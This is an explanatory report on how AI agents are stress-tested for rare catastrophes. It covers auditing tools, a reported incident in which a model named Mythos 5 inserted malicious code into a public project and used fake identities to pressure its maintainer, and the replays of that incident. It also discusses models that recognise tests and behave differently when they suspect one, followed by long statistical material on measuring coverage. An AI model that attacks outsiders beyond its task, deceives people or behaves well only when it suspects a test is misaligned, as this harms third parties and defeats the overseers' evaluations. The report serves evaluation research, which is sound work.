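Testers of language models now generate many of their runs automatically. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source tool it launched in October 2025, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. As Anthropic describes it, a language model called the auditor then plays the user, invents tools and makes up their results, and a judge model scores the transcript. In the first release, Anthropic applied 111 seed instructions to 14 models and found deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios.

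According to Petri's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, testers can also write their own seeds and scoring scales, so the seeds could come from an expert scenario and the scales from its features. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach. This helps it find misbehaviour, but the runs are then no longer random draws, so a tester who wants to estimate how often a behaviour occurs should switch rewinding off.

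Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, measures one chosen behaviour at a time. Researchers describe the behaviour, and Bloom writes scenarios to test for it, runs them and scores the results. In a published comparison, Anthropic tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage under instruction. It ran three sets of 100 runs per model for each behaviour, or 19,200 runs in all. The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. If none of a model's 300 runs reaches that score, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1%, but only for the kinds of scenario that Claude Opus 4.1, the language model Bloom uses, tends to write.

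*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous capabilities, and people specified more of its structure. It has 979 scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, each under six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time or money, for a total of 5,874 tasks. Its 6,648 tools are simulated. In every task the model can choose a safe tool or a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The model receives an explicit warning about the harmful tool, and the safe tool always returns an error.

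Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harmful tools in 79.0% of cases under pressure. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names but left the warnings unchanged, which suggests that o4-mini relied heavily on how a tool's name sounded. These rates come from tests in which the safe route never works. To predict how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, a tester would also need to know how often safe tools fail there and how often each kind of pressure arises.

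### An incident during a test

A real event in July 2026 showed how much inputs matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

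Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 with that model (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of 35. The other five models had no such run, but they had only 44 runs between them. With about nine runs each, any one of them could have had a true rate of nearly 30% and still had a 5% chance of producing none.

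Even the 21% figure is hard to generalise to other settings. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

Pre-release tests can miss such behaviour because they leave out the conditions that produce it. Anthropic reports that its pre-release tests gave no warning of the four incidents it had disclosed separately. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

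### Replaying the incident

In October 2026 AISI published a set of simulated replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the record of the most serious run and stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced the history up to that point with a summary, as agents do on long tasks, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions. The researchers also added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They tested nine levels of clarification 25 times each, for a total of 225 runs per model.

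Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. After about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often when it resumed the task. A model's answers to questions are therefore a poor substitute for recorded runs.

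Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is consistent with the 21% from the original test because a replay begins after the agent has failed by ordinary means and found a possible target. It therefore measures the chance of an attack given that the agent has got that far. If only one run in 43 gets that far, the overall chance of this particular attack is 0.83/43, or about 2%.

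Järviniemi and colleagues also generated 100 scenarios to test whether the behaviour was peculiar to one transcript, and ran each one several times per model in AISI's version of Petri. Every scenario opened with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

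| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The rule of three gives upper bounds of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. Both are probably too low, because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. If the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, each model has had closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

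The zero rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 also have different explanations. The reasons Opus 5.5 wrote for stopping short of an attack mostly concerned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's mostly concerned practical obstacles, so its rate could rise in a setting where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's length limit and ended early.

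### When a model suspects a test

All these rates are accurate only if a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and it may not. The measured failure rate will be too high if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated and so does things it would avoid in reality, or too low if it recognises that its conduct is being tested and behaves unusually well.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in the models' written reasoning. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra was right about the fabrication, so its 32% attack rate is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

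Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked far less. The fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1% or less may reflect better conduct or better recognition of tests, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The same doubt applies to an earlier study in which UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two Claude models. AISI said it couldn't rule out an effect of test awareness and had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

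A model can say it is in a simulation when it isn't. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated during the July incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in real internal use. They therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

One remedy is to make the simulation more convincing. In tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), Anthropic's researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The simulated runs were then judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, while the rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results for reward hacking, though even the improved runs lost about two-thirds of the comparisons.

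For each run, testers can also record whether the model wrote that it suspected a test, then compare failure rates with and without such statements. The comparison is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the others in ways that also affect its behaviour.

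## Measuring whether the range covers the scenario

AI testers use the word "coverage" for three different comparisons between a scenario region and a set of recorded runs. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another.

### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage can mean how much of a list of risks a test suite addresses. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The language model's labels had agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. None of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Most of the benchmarks were general, such as collections of exam questions, so the result doesn't extend to specialised safety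 tests.

Coverage can also mean how many of the possible conditions the tests have tried. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for gaps in three safety benchmarks for agents that use software tools. They turned the failures in each benchmark into a short list of safety rules, gave the agent those rules, and generated new situations. If the agent still acted unsafely, they counted the situation as missed by the benchmark. They report that the benchmarks missed more than 20% of unsafe patterns, but the rate in the main experiment ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% depending on the benchmark, the environment and the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 it was between 6.6% and 13.4%. The rate partly reflects the model's ability, because a stronger model can apply a rule to cases that the rule doesn't mention.

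In a reverse stress test, coverage means how much of the scenario region the behaviour range covers, which depends on what the system does as well as on what the testers try. A test suite for the storage agent could list data loss as a risk and try every possible fault in the backup tool, and the agent might still keep the customer records safe in every run. The suite would then have good coverage in the other two senses, but the behaviour range would not reach the scenario region at all.

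### Counting runs and measuring gaps

The most direct measure is the share of runs that land inside the region:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{number of runs inside the region}}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

The storage agent's true rate is 0.078%, so about eight of 10,000 runs would land inside the region, give or take three. The share of runs inside the region is easy to explain and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But if no run lands inside, the share is zero however close the agent came to disaster.

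A single share also doesn't show which part of the region the runs reached. Because the scale of deletion, *x*₁, and the delay, *x*₂, tend to rise together, nearly all runs in the region *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 6 have similar values of both, like expert A's scenario at (3, 3). In expert B's scenario, at (5, 1), the deletion score exceeds the delay score by 4. Only about one run in ten trillion would land in the region with a difference that large. A tester could therefore correctly report that the range reaches the region and still have no evidence about expert B's scenario. It makes sense to report coverage for each scenario as well as for the whole region.

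To see near misses, testers can measure the distance from a scenario *s* to the closest of the runs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, where each run is now a point with two coordinates:

$$d(s) = \min_i \lVert s - x_i \rVert$$

In a batch of 1,000 runs, the closest run to expert A's point is typically about 0.35 units away, and the closest to expert B's is about 2.2 units away. A gap of two units is equivalent to a hundredth as many deleted copies or a delay one-sixteenth as long. The tester can also read the closest run to see what happened in it. But the distance shrinks as runs accumulate, even if the system hasn't changed, and a single unusual run can make it small.

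Developers of image generators have a similar problem, since they want to know whether the generated pictures show the full variety of real ones. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two scores for this. They draw a ball around each real picture, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. With *N* real pictures, *M* generated pictures *Y*₁, …, *Y*_M, and *B*ᵢ for the ball around the *i*-th real picture, the scores are:

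$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i] \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage is therefore the share of balls that contain at least one generated picture, and density is high when generated pictures fall where real ones are closely packed. If both sets come from the same distribution, density averages 1 and coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ in large samples, which is about 0.97 for *k* = 5.

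In a reverse stress test, the experts' scenarios replace the real pictures and the runs replace the generated ones. Most runs of any tolerably safe system are far from a catastrophe, so the density score will be close to zero and of little use. The coverage score is the share of scenarios that have a run nearby, but "nearby" depends on how closely the scenarios are packed. With only two experts and *k* = 1, each ball has a radius of 2.83, the distance between their points. A run at (1.5, 1.5), in which the agent deletes about 3,200 copies and someone notices after eight hours, falls inside expert A's ball. With 1,000 runs, both balls would almost certainly contain at least one, so the coverage score would be 100% even if no run had reached the region. Naeem and colleagues used 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. A tester who wanted that many scenarios would have to generate most of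 them by computer, and how the computer spread them over the region would affect the score.

The scores have weaknesses even in their original field. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such scores, including density and coverage, on 14 kinds of artificial problem with known answers. Every score failed many of the checks for outliers, changes of scale, heavy tails and large numbers of dimensions. In one problem, two distributions differ completely in one dimension and match in all the others. This resembles a catastrophe that differs from an ordinary run in only one fatal detail. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as samples grow very large. Researchers have proposed fixes, such as limiting the radius of the balls, but testers should at least try any score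 on artificial runs with known coverage before relying on it.

### Allowing for the shape of the runs

An ordinary straight-line distance gives every direction equal weight, although runs vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, corrects for this. Its square is:

$$D^2(s) = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

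Here *μ* is the average run and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each feature varies and how strongly the features move together. For the storage agent, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the formula simplifies to:

$$D^2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{3.6} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{0.4}$$

The two denominators are the variances of the sum and of the difference. Both experts' scenarios have a sum of 6, which contributes 36/3.6 = 10. Expert A's scenario has no difference between the features, so its total is 10. Expert B's has a difference of 4, which adds 16/0.4 = 40, for a total of 50. In the recorded runs, very large deletions usually go unnoticed for a long time. Expert B's scenario breaks that pattern because someone notices the deletion of ten million copies after four hours. Both scenarios lie on the same edge of the same region, but expert B's is much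 less like anything the agent has done.

Because the features in this example follow bell curves, the chance that a run is at least as far out as a given point is e^(−D²/2). This is about 0.007 for expert A's scenario and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for expert B's.

The figure of 0.007 is nine times the agent's rate of catastrophe because it counts runs far out in any direction. For example, a harmless run at (1, −1), in which the agent deletes 1,000 copies and someone notices within 15 minutes, also has a squared distance of 10. The measure indicates how unusual a run is, not how dangerous it is. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, make a similar distinction in tests of autonomous robots and vehicles. They define edge cases by their rarity and critical cases by safety risk, and point out that typical situations can be critical too.

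The tiny probability for expert B's scenario also depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. Suppose the runs had the same averages, spreads and correlation but followed a Student *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard model for data with thick tails. The chance of a run at least as far out would be (1 + D²/2)⁻², which is about 0.03 for expert A's scenario and 0.0015 for expert B's. The second figure is 100 million times higher than under the bell curve. If the tester assumes nothing about the shape, they can conclude only that the probability is at most 2/D², or 4% for expert B's scenario. A thousand runs would probably be enough to tell the *t* distribution from the bell curve, but not to rule out every tail that would make expert B's scenario much more likely than 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Reporting the distance is therefore safer than reporting the probability.

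Banking researchers use the same distance to choose relevant past data. In *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, Sparviero and Viola (2026) start from a shock to one asset class and work out what the other markets would most plausibly do. One version of their method then simulates crises by resampling past observations within a certain Mahalanobis distance of that scenario, drawing closer ones more often. This works only if some past observations resemble the scenario, and a tester who tried it with expert B's scenario would find no runs to resample.

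Data depth avoids the assumption that the runs form an ellipse. The version that the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1975 draws every possible straight line through the scenario and finds the one with the smallest share of runs on one side:

$$\text{depth}(s) = \min_{u} P(u \cdot X \ge u \cdot s)$$

The vector *u* sets the direction of the line, and *X* is a random run. A point in the middle of a symmetrical cloud has a depth of 0.5, and points further out have lower values. Expert A's scenario has a depth of 0.00078. This equals the chance of a run landing in the region, because the region's edge is the line through (3, 3) that cuts off the fewest runs. Expert B's scenario has a depth of about 8 × 10⁻¹³.

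Those figures come from the full distribution, but a tester has only a sample. The estimated depth is zero whenever a line through the scenario has no recorded runs on one side. With 1,000 runs, this would happen to expert A's scenario at least 46% of the time, and the tester could then not tell it from expert B's. Depth can also mislead when the runs form separate clusters. If the agent deletes either almost nothing or everything, a scenario halfway between has high depth even though no run has come near it.

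The conformal rank turns any of these measures into a percentage with a guarantee. The tester chooses a score for strangeness, such as the squared Mahalanobis distance, and computes it for *n* runs and for the scenario. The rank is:

$$r = \frac{1 + \text{number of runs at least as strange as the scenario}}{n+1}$$

If the scenario were one more run from the same source, the chance of a rank of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This guarantee holds only if the tester computes the average and covariance from a separate set of runs. With 999 runs, about seven would typically be as strange as expert A's scenario, giving it a rank of about 0.008. None would be as strange as expert B's, so its rank would be 1/1000, or 0.001.

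With 999 runs, the rank can't fall below 1/1000, so a scenario just beyond the most extreme run gets the same rank as one far beyond it. The tester would need about 70 billion runs to reach the 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ that the bell curve gives for expert B's scenario. This limit can be frustrating, but 999 runs can't support a probability that small, which comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

### Comparing whole trajectories

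Two runs can end with the same deletion and the same delay but take different routes. To compare routes, testers need a measure that applies to whole trajectories. One option is to keep the nearest-neighbour scores and define a distance between sequences. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) does this for density and coverage with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences until they line up as well as possible. Dynamic time warping would be a poor choice for the storage agent, because stretching time could make a one-hour delay look like a 64-hour one.

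Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of trajectories as groups. It requires a kernel, a function *k* that gives the similarity of any two trajectories. If *X* and *X*′ are random members of one collection and *Y* and *Y*′ are random members of the other, then:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)]$$

*E* stands for the average. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two runs, 0.7 between two expert scenarios, and 0.1 between a run and a scenario. The squared discrepancy is then 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.1. If both collections came from the same distribution, the three averages would be equal and the discrepancy would be zero. Statisticians test whether two samples came from the same distribution by checking whether the discrepancy is larger than chance would produce.

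This makes it unsuitable for detecting rare catastrophes. If a small fraction *ε* of an agent's runs are catastrophic and the rest match those of a perfectly safe agent, the MMD between the two agents is only *ε* times the MMD between catastrophic and safe runs. For the storage agent *ε* is 0.00078, so the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. The measure is more useful if testers first select the runs that reached the region and then compare those with the experts' stories. A large discrepancy would suggest that the agent causes the predicted disaster by a route the experts did not foresee.

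The kernel needs some way to describe a trajectory, and path signatures provide one. A signature is a list of numbers computed from a path through several quantities. The first-order terms are the total change in each quantity, and the second-order terms depend on the order in which the changes happened. For two quantities *a* and *b* that start at zero, one second-order term is:

$$S_{ab} = \int_0^T a(t)\,db(t)$$

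Let *a* be the share of backups deleted and *b* the share of live records deleted. Both reach 1 if the agent deletes everything. If it deletes all the backups first, *a* is already 1 while *b* rises, so the term equals 1. If it deletes the live records first, *a* is still 0 while *b* rises, so the term equals 0. If it deletes both at the same steady rate, the term equals 1/2. The end state is the same in all three cases, but an agent that leaves the backups until last gives people more time to step in. Higher-order terms capture more complicated sequences in the same way.

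Signatures don't depend on how fast the path is travelled, so a tester who cares about delays has to add time as another quantity. A tester who tracks only one quantity also has to add time, because the signature of a one-dimensional path depends only on the path's total change.

Andrès, Boumezoued and Jourdain (2024), in *Signature-based validation of real-world economic scenarios*, tested whether this approach finds errors that simpler checks miss. Insurers simulate thousands of possible economic futures and usually check them by comparing the simulated values with history at a single date, such as the end of the year. Andrès and colleagues fitted two models to the volatility of the American stock market and two to American inflation. They split the historical record into one-year paths, 22 for volatility and 72 for inflation, and compared these with 1,000 simulated paths from each model.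 The table gives the p-values, the chances of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model were correct.

| Model | Check on yearly changes | Signature test |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility, standard model | 0.085 | 0.0008 |
| Volatility, model with rougher paths | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Inflation, independent monthly changes | 0.12 | 0.0000 |
| Inflation, switching between high and low periods | 0.13 | 0.69 |

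At the usual threshold of 0.05, the check on yearly changes accepts all four models. The signature test rejects two of them because their paths during the year look wrong, even though their yearly changes look right. The result for inflation is especially clear, since the check on yearly changes gave almost the same p-value for both models. A tester who compares only *x*₁ and *x*₂ at the end of each run is checking the same way the insurers did and could miss the same kind of error.

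The test's chance of detecting a real difference (its power) depended heavily on how the researchers represented the paths. In one simulation, two pairs of economic variables differed only in whether the variables were correlated. The basic test detected a correlation of 0.5 less than 2% of the time. When the researchers used monthly changes instead of levels and paired each path with a delayed copy of itself, the test detected the correlation more than 98% of the time, with only 30 paths in the smaller sample. They found no general rule for choosing the representation. For users with no prior knowledge, they suggest running the test with every combination of settings and using the majority result.

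Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025) also warn, in *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, that the signature MMD test often misses real differences when data are limited, and show that rescaling the paths beforehand can help. Ten thousand runs of the storage agent would produce only about eight catastrophic ones. Finding no difference between those eight and the experts' stories would therefore be weak evidence that the experts had described the right route.

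### Why raw likelihood misleads

If we fit a probability model to the runs and use it to calculate how likely the scenario is, the result for a whole trajectory depends mostly on its length. Suppose a routine run consists of 200 actions, each with a probability of 90% given what came before. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A disastrous run of 20 actions, each with a probability of only 50%, has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. The disastrous run is over 1,000 times more likely than the routine one, although each of its actions is less likely. This happens because there are far more possible long sequences, so each has a smaller share of the total probability.

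The same problem arises when there are many features. Suppose a tester records 100 independent features, each following a standard bell curve. The probability density is highest where every feature is exactly average, about 5 × 10²¹ times higher than at a typical run. Yet a typical run lies about 10 units from that point, because 100 small deviations add up, and the chance of a run within 5 units is less than one in ten trillion. A scenario near that point would have a very high likelihood and still be unlike any run the system has produced.

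Measuring distance across many features can also hide a serious danger when only one feature is extreme. If 99 features of a scenario are ordinary and one is five standard deviations above average, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance is 99 + 25 = 124. Ordinary runs average 100, and about 5% of them exceed 124, so the scenario looks only mildly unusual, even though only one run in 1.7 million would be as far from average on the extreme feature. Ranking the scenario against recorded runs corrects for the number of features, but it doesn't make the extreme one easier to detect. Testers therefore have good reason to use a few features chosen for their connection with the harm.

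### How the choice of features can reverse the verdict

The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the tester switches from hours to minutes or replaces two features with their sum and difference, but it changes if the tester drops a feature or switches from a logarithmic scale to an ordinary one. The table shows the squared distance of both experts' scenarios under three descriptions of the same runs. The figures in brackets are the probability of a run at least that far out if runs follow a normal distribution.

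| Features | Expert A's scenario | Expert B's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and delay, logarithmic scales | 10 (0.007) | 50 (1.4 × 10⁻¹¹) |
| Copies and delay, ordinary scales | 97 (about 10⁻²¹) | about 280,000 (effectively zero) |
| Delay only | 9 (0.003) | 1 (0.3) |

On ordinary scales, expert A's scenario goes from something the agent approaches about once in 150 runs to something apparently impossible, even though the agent hasn't changed. The probability is wrong because the numbers of copies and hours have a long tail of large values that a bell curve doesn't fit. A conformal rank would avoid that mistake but would still depend on which features went into the score.

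If the tester keeps only the delay, the order of the two scenarios reverses. Expert B's scenario becomes ordinary, because people often take four hours to notice a deletion, while expert A's becomes the rare one. No calculation on the delay alone could reveal this error, because the delay leaves out the ten million deleted copies.

Testers sometimes let a neural network choose the features by converting each picture or transcript into a list of numbers called an embedding, but this doesn't remove the problem. Naeem and colleagues compared embeddings from a network trained on photographs with those from an untrained network. For handwritten digits and images of sound, which look very different from photographs, the untrained network gave more sensible comparisons. An embedding trained on ordinary office documents might likewise be poor at separating a routine clean-up from a catastrophic one.

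The best way to guard against a result that depends on the choice of features is to fix the features, their scales and the measure before looking at the runs, then repeat the calculation with a few reasonable alternatives. If a scenario stays close to the behaviour range under all of them, the choice of features is unlikely to explain the result. If the result changes, the tester should report both versions and which choice caused the difference.

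### Putting a number on extremeness

All these measures compare a scenario with every recorded run, but whether behaviour is extreme often depends on the situation. Deleting 100,000 copies is normal during a yearly clear-out of expired files but alarming on an ordinary day. In *How corner is a corner case?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe a way to measure extremeness relative to the situation, for tests of self-driving cars on highways.

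They measure danger by the smallest time gap between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another occupying it. For a given second of observed traffic, *H*, they estimate the distribution *F_H* of the smallest gap *y* over the next seven seconds. The percentile of a particular future is then:

$$p = 1 - F_H(y)$$

At the 90th percentile, only a tenth of the natural continuations of the same traffic would be at least as dangerous. The same gap can have very different percentiles depending on how many vehicles are on the road. With three to five vehicles, a gap of one second or less occurred in about 32% of recorded futures, so a one-second gap is around the 68th percentile. With nine or more, it occurred in about 61%, so the same gap is around the 39th percentile.

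Each recorded second of traffic has only one real future, so Liu and colleagues trained a model on 9,913 clips to estimate the distribution of possible futures from similar situations. A second model generates traffic at whatever percentile the tester requests. In 1,422 of 1,440 attempts (98.75%), the result was within 0.05 of the requested percentile, as measured against the estimated distribution. Giving a generator the percentile as an input worked only about 17% of the time. Most of the accuracy came from repeatedly measuring the distance from the requested percentile during generation and adjusting the vehicles to reduce it.

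Scenarios at higher percentiles were also harder to drive in, though only at the top of the range. When a standard driving program took over one of the cars, it braked hard in 3.8% of scenarios at the 10th percentile, 4.5% at the 70th and 12.9% at the 90th, compared with 3.1% in the recorded traffic. At the 90th percentile, another vehicle hit the car from behind in 14.6% of scenarios, but the other vehicles followed fixed paths and couldn't brake, so this figure overstates the danger.

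Testers of AI agents could use the same idea. It would be easier for them in one respect, because they can restart the storage agent a thousand times from the same instruction and folder layout and observe the distribution directly, whereas nobody can replay a second of real traffic. They could then calculate the percentile of the expert's scenario among those runs.

The method has not been tested near the extremes that matter in a reverse stress test. Liu and colleagues tested nothing above the 90th percentile, which one natural future in ten reaches or exceeds, while the storage agent's catastrophe begins at about the 99.92nd percentile of the combined score *x*₁ + *x*₂. A tolerance of 0.05 is too coarse at that level, because a one-in-20 event and a one-in-a-million event would count as the same. The percentile is also only as accurate as the estimated distribution it comes from, which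 has the least data in its tail.

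## Searching backward from the catastrophe to its likeliest causes

A backward search looks for the most likely way the system could move from the behavior in its recorded runs into the scenario region. Measuring the distance between the two doesn't identify this path. If the model is simple enough, a formula gives the exact answer. For an agent that acts over many steps, the tester needs a simulator and a program that learns which conditions lead to the catastrophe.

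### The likeliest point in the region

The mathematics comes from banking. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) set a minimum plausibility and searched for the largest loss among the scenarios that met it. *Stress scenario selection by empirical likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2015) instead fixed the loss and searched for the most likely scenario that would cause it. As in the opening bank example, the most likely scenario is the one with the highest probability density.

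The problem has an exact solution if the risk factors, *x*, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to several quantities) centred on zero, and the disaster happens when a weighted sum of them, *w*·*x*, reaches a threshold *u*. The density is then proportional to e^(−D²/2), where *D*² = *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, so the likeliest disaster is the one with the smallest distance. It must lie on the edge of the region, because from any point further in, a small step towards the average raises the density without leaving the region. At the best point on the edge, the distance must grow fastest in the direction of *w*, since otherwise a move along the edge would shorten it. This means that Σ⁻¹*x* = λ*w* for some number λ, or *x* = λΣ*w*. The condition *w*·*x* = *u* then fixes λ, and the solution is:

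$$x^* = \frac{\Sigma w\,u}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

For the storage agent, the weights are (1, 1) and the threshold is 6. Both features have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so Σ*w* is (1.8, 1.8) and *w*ᵀΣ*w* is 3.6. The most likely catastrophe is therefore 1.8 × 6/3.6 = 3 on each feature, which is expert A's point, (3, 3). Expert B's point, (5, 1), has a squared distance of 50, compared with 10 for expert A's, so its density is lower by a factor of e^((50−10)/2) = e²⁰, or about 485 million.

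Under the thick-tailed *t* distribution from the previous section, (3, 3) is still the most likely catastrophe, but its density is only about 80 times that of expert B's point, rather than 485 million times. A tester who isn't sure how thick the tails are can therefore defend the ranking of the two scenarios but not the size of the ratio between them.

Breuer and colleagues set a limit on how improbable a scenario can be and look for the worst one within it. This also leads to (3, 3), which has the highest sum of all points with a squared distance of at most 10. Their version suits a tester who can say how improbable an event is worth preparing for, but not how bad it would be.

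A third version fixes a single risk factor and fills in the rest. Sparviero and Viola show that when the factors are normally distributed, the most likely values of the others are their averages given the fixed one. If the storage agent's delay score is 3, the most likely deletion score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, or about 25,000 copies. The two scores sum to 5.4, which falls short of the catastrophic region. An expert who started from a weekend without supervision and filled in the most plausible details would therefore describe an incident that isn't quite a catastrophe. To find the most likely catastrophe, the tester has to fix the level of harm instead of a single factor.

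When the distribution is unknown, the tester can work from recorded cases. Glasserman and colleagues average the observations in which the loss reached a chosen threshold and put a confidence region around the average. The average is somewhat more severe than the likeliest case because it includes losses far beyond the threshold. They therefore multiply it by a correction that depends on the distribution's tail. For large losses, the correction approaches 1 for a normal distribution and (ν − 1)/ν for a *t* distribution with ν degrees of freedom. They estimate about 5 to 7 degrees of freedom for market data, which gives a correction of 0.80 to 0.86.

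With four degrees of freedom, the storage agent's average catastrophe would be at about (4.1, 4.1). Multiplying by 3/4 gives about (3.1, 3.1), which is close to the true answer. The method relies on averaging catastrophes, but under the bell curve 10,000 runs of the agent contain only about eight. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends the estimator to tails with few observations, using statistical methods designed for extremes.

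### From a likely outcome to a likely path

In the bank example, house prices and unemployment were causes of the loss, but the storage agent's two features are results of a run. The point (3, 3) therefore describes how big the most likely catastrophe is and how long it goes unnoticed, not its cause. In Expert A's scenario, the cause was a mislabelled folder on a Friday afternoon. A vague instruction or a faulty backup tool might lead to (3, 3) more often, but the tester has to run the agent to find out, because no formula links such conditions to the outcome.

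Adaptive stress testing is a way to organise those runs. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a game in which a second program plays against the system under test. At each step of a simulated run, that program chooses a disturbance, which is anything in the surroundings that normally happens by chance. For the storage agent, it might decide that the backup tool fails silently or that nobody looks at the alerts until Monday. The agent responds as it normally would. The aim is to find the sequence of disturbances with the highest probability among those that end in the set of failures, *E*:

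$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at that step, and *p* is the probability model for disturbances. The program learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it receives a score and adjusts its choices to raise it. The score has three parts:

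$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

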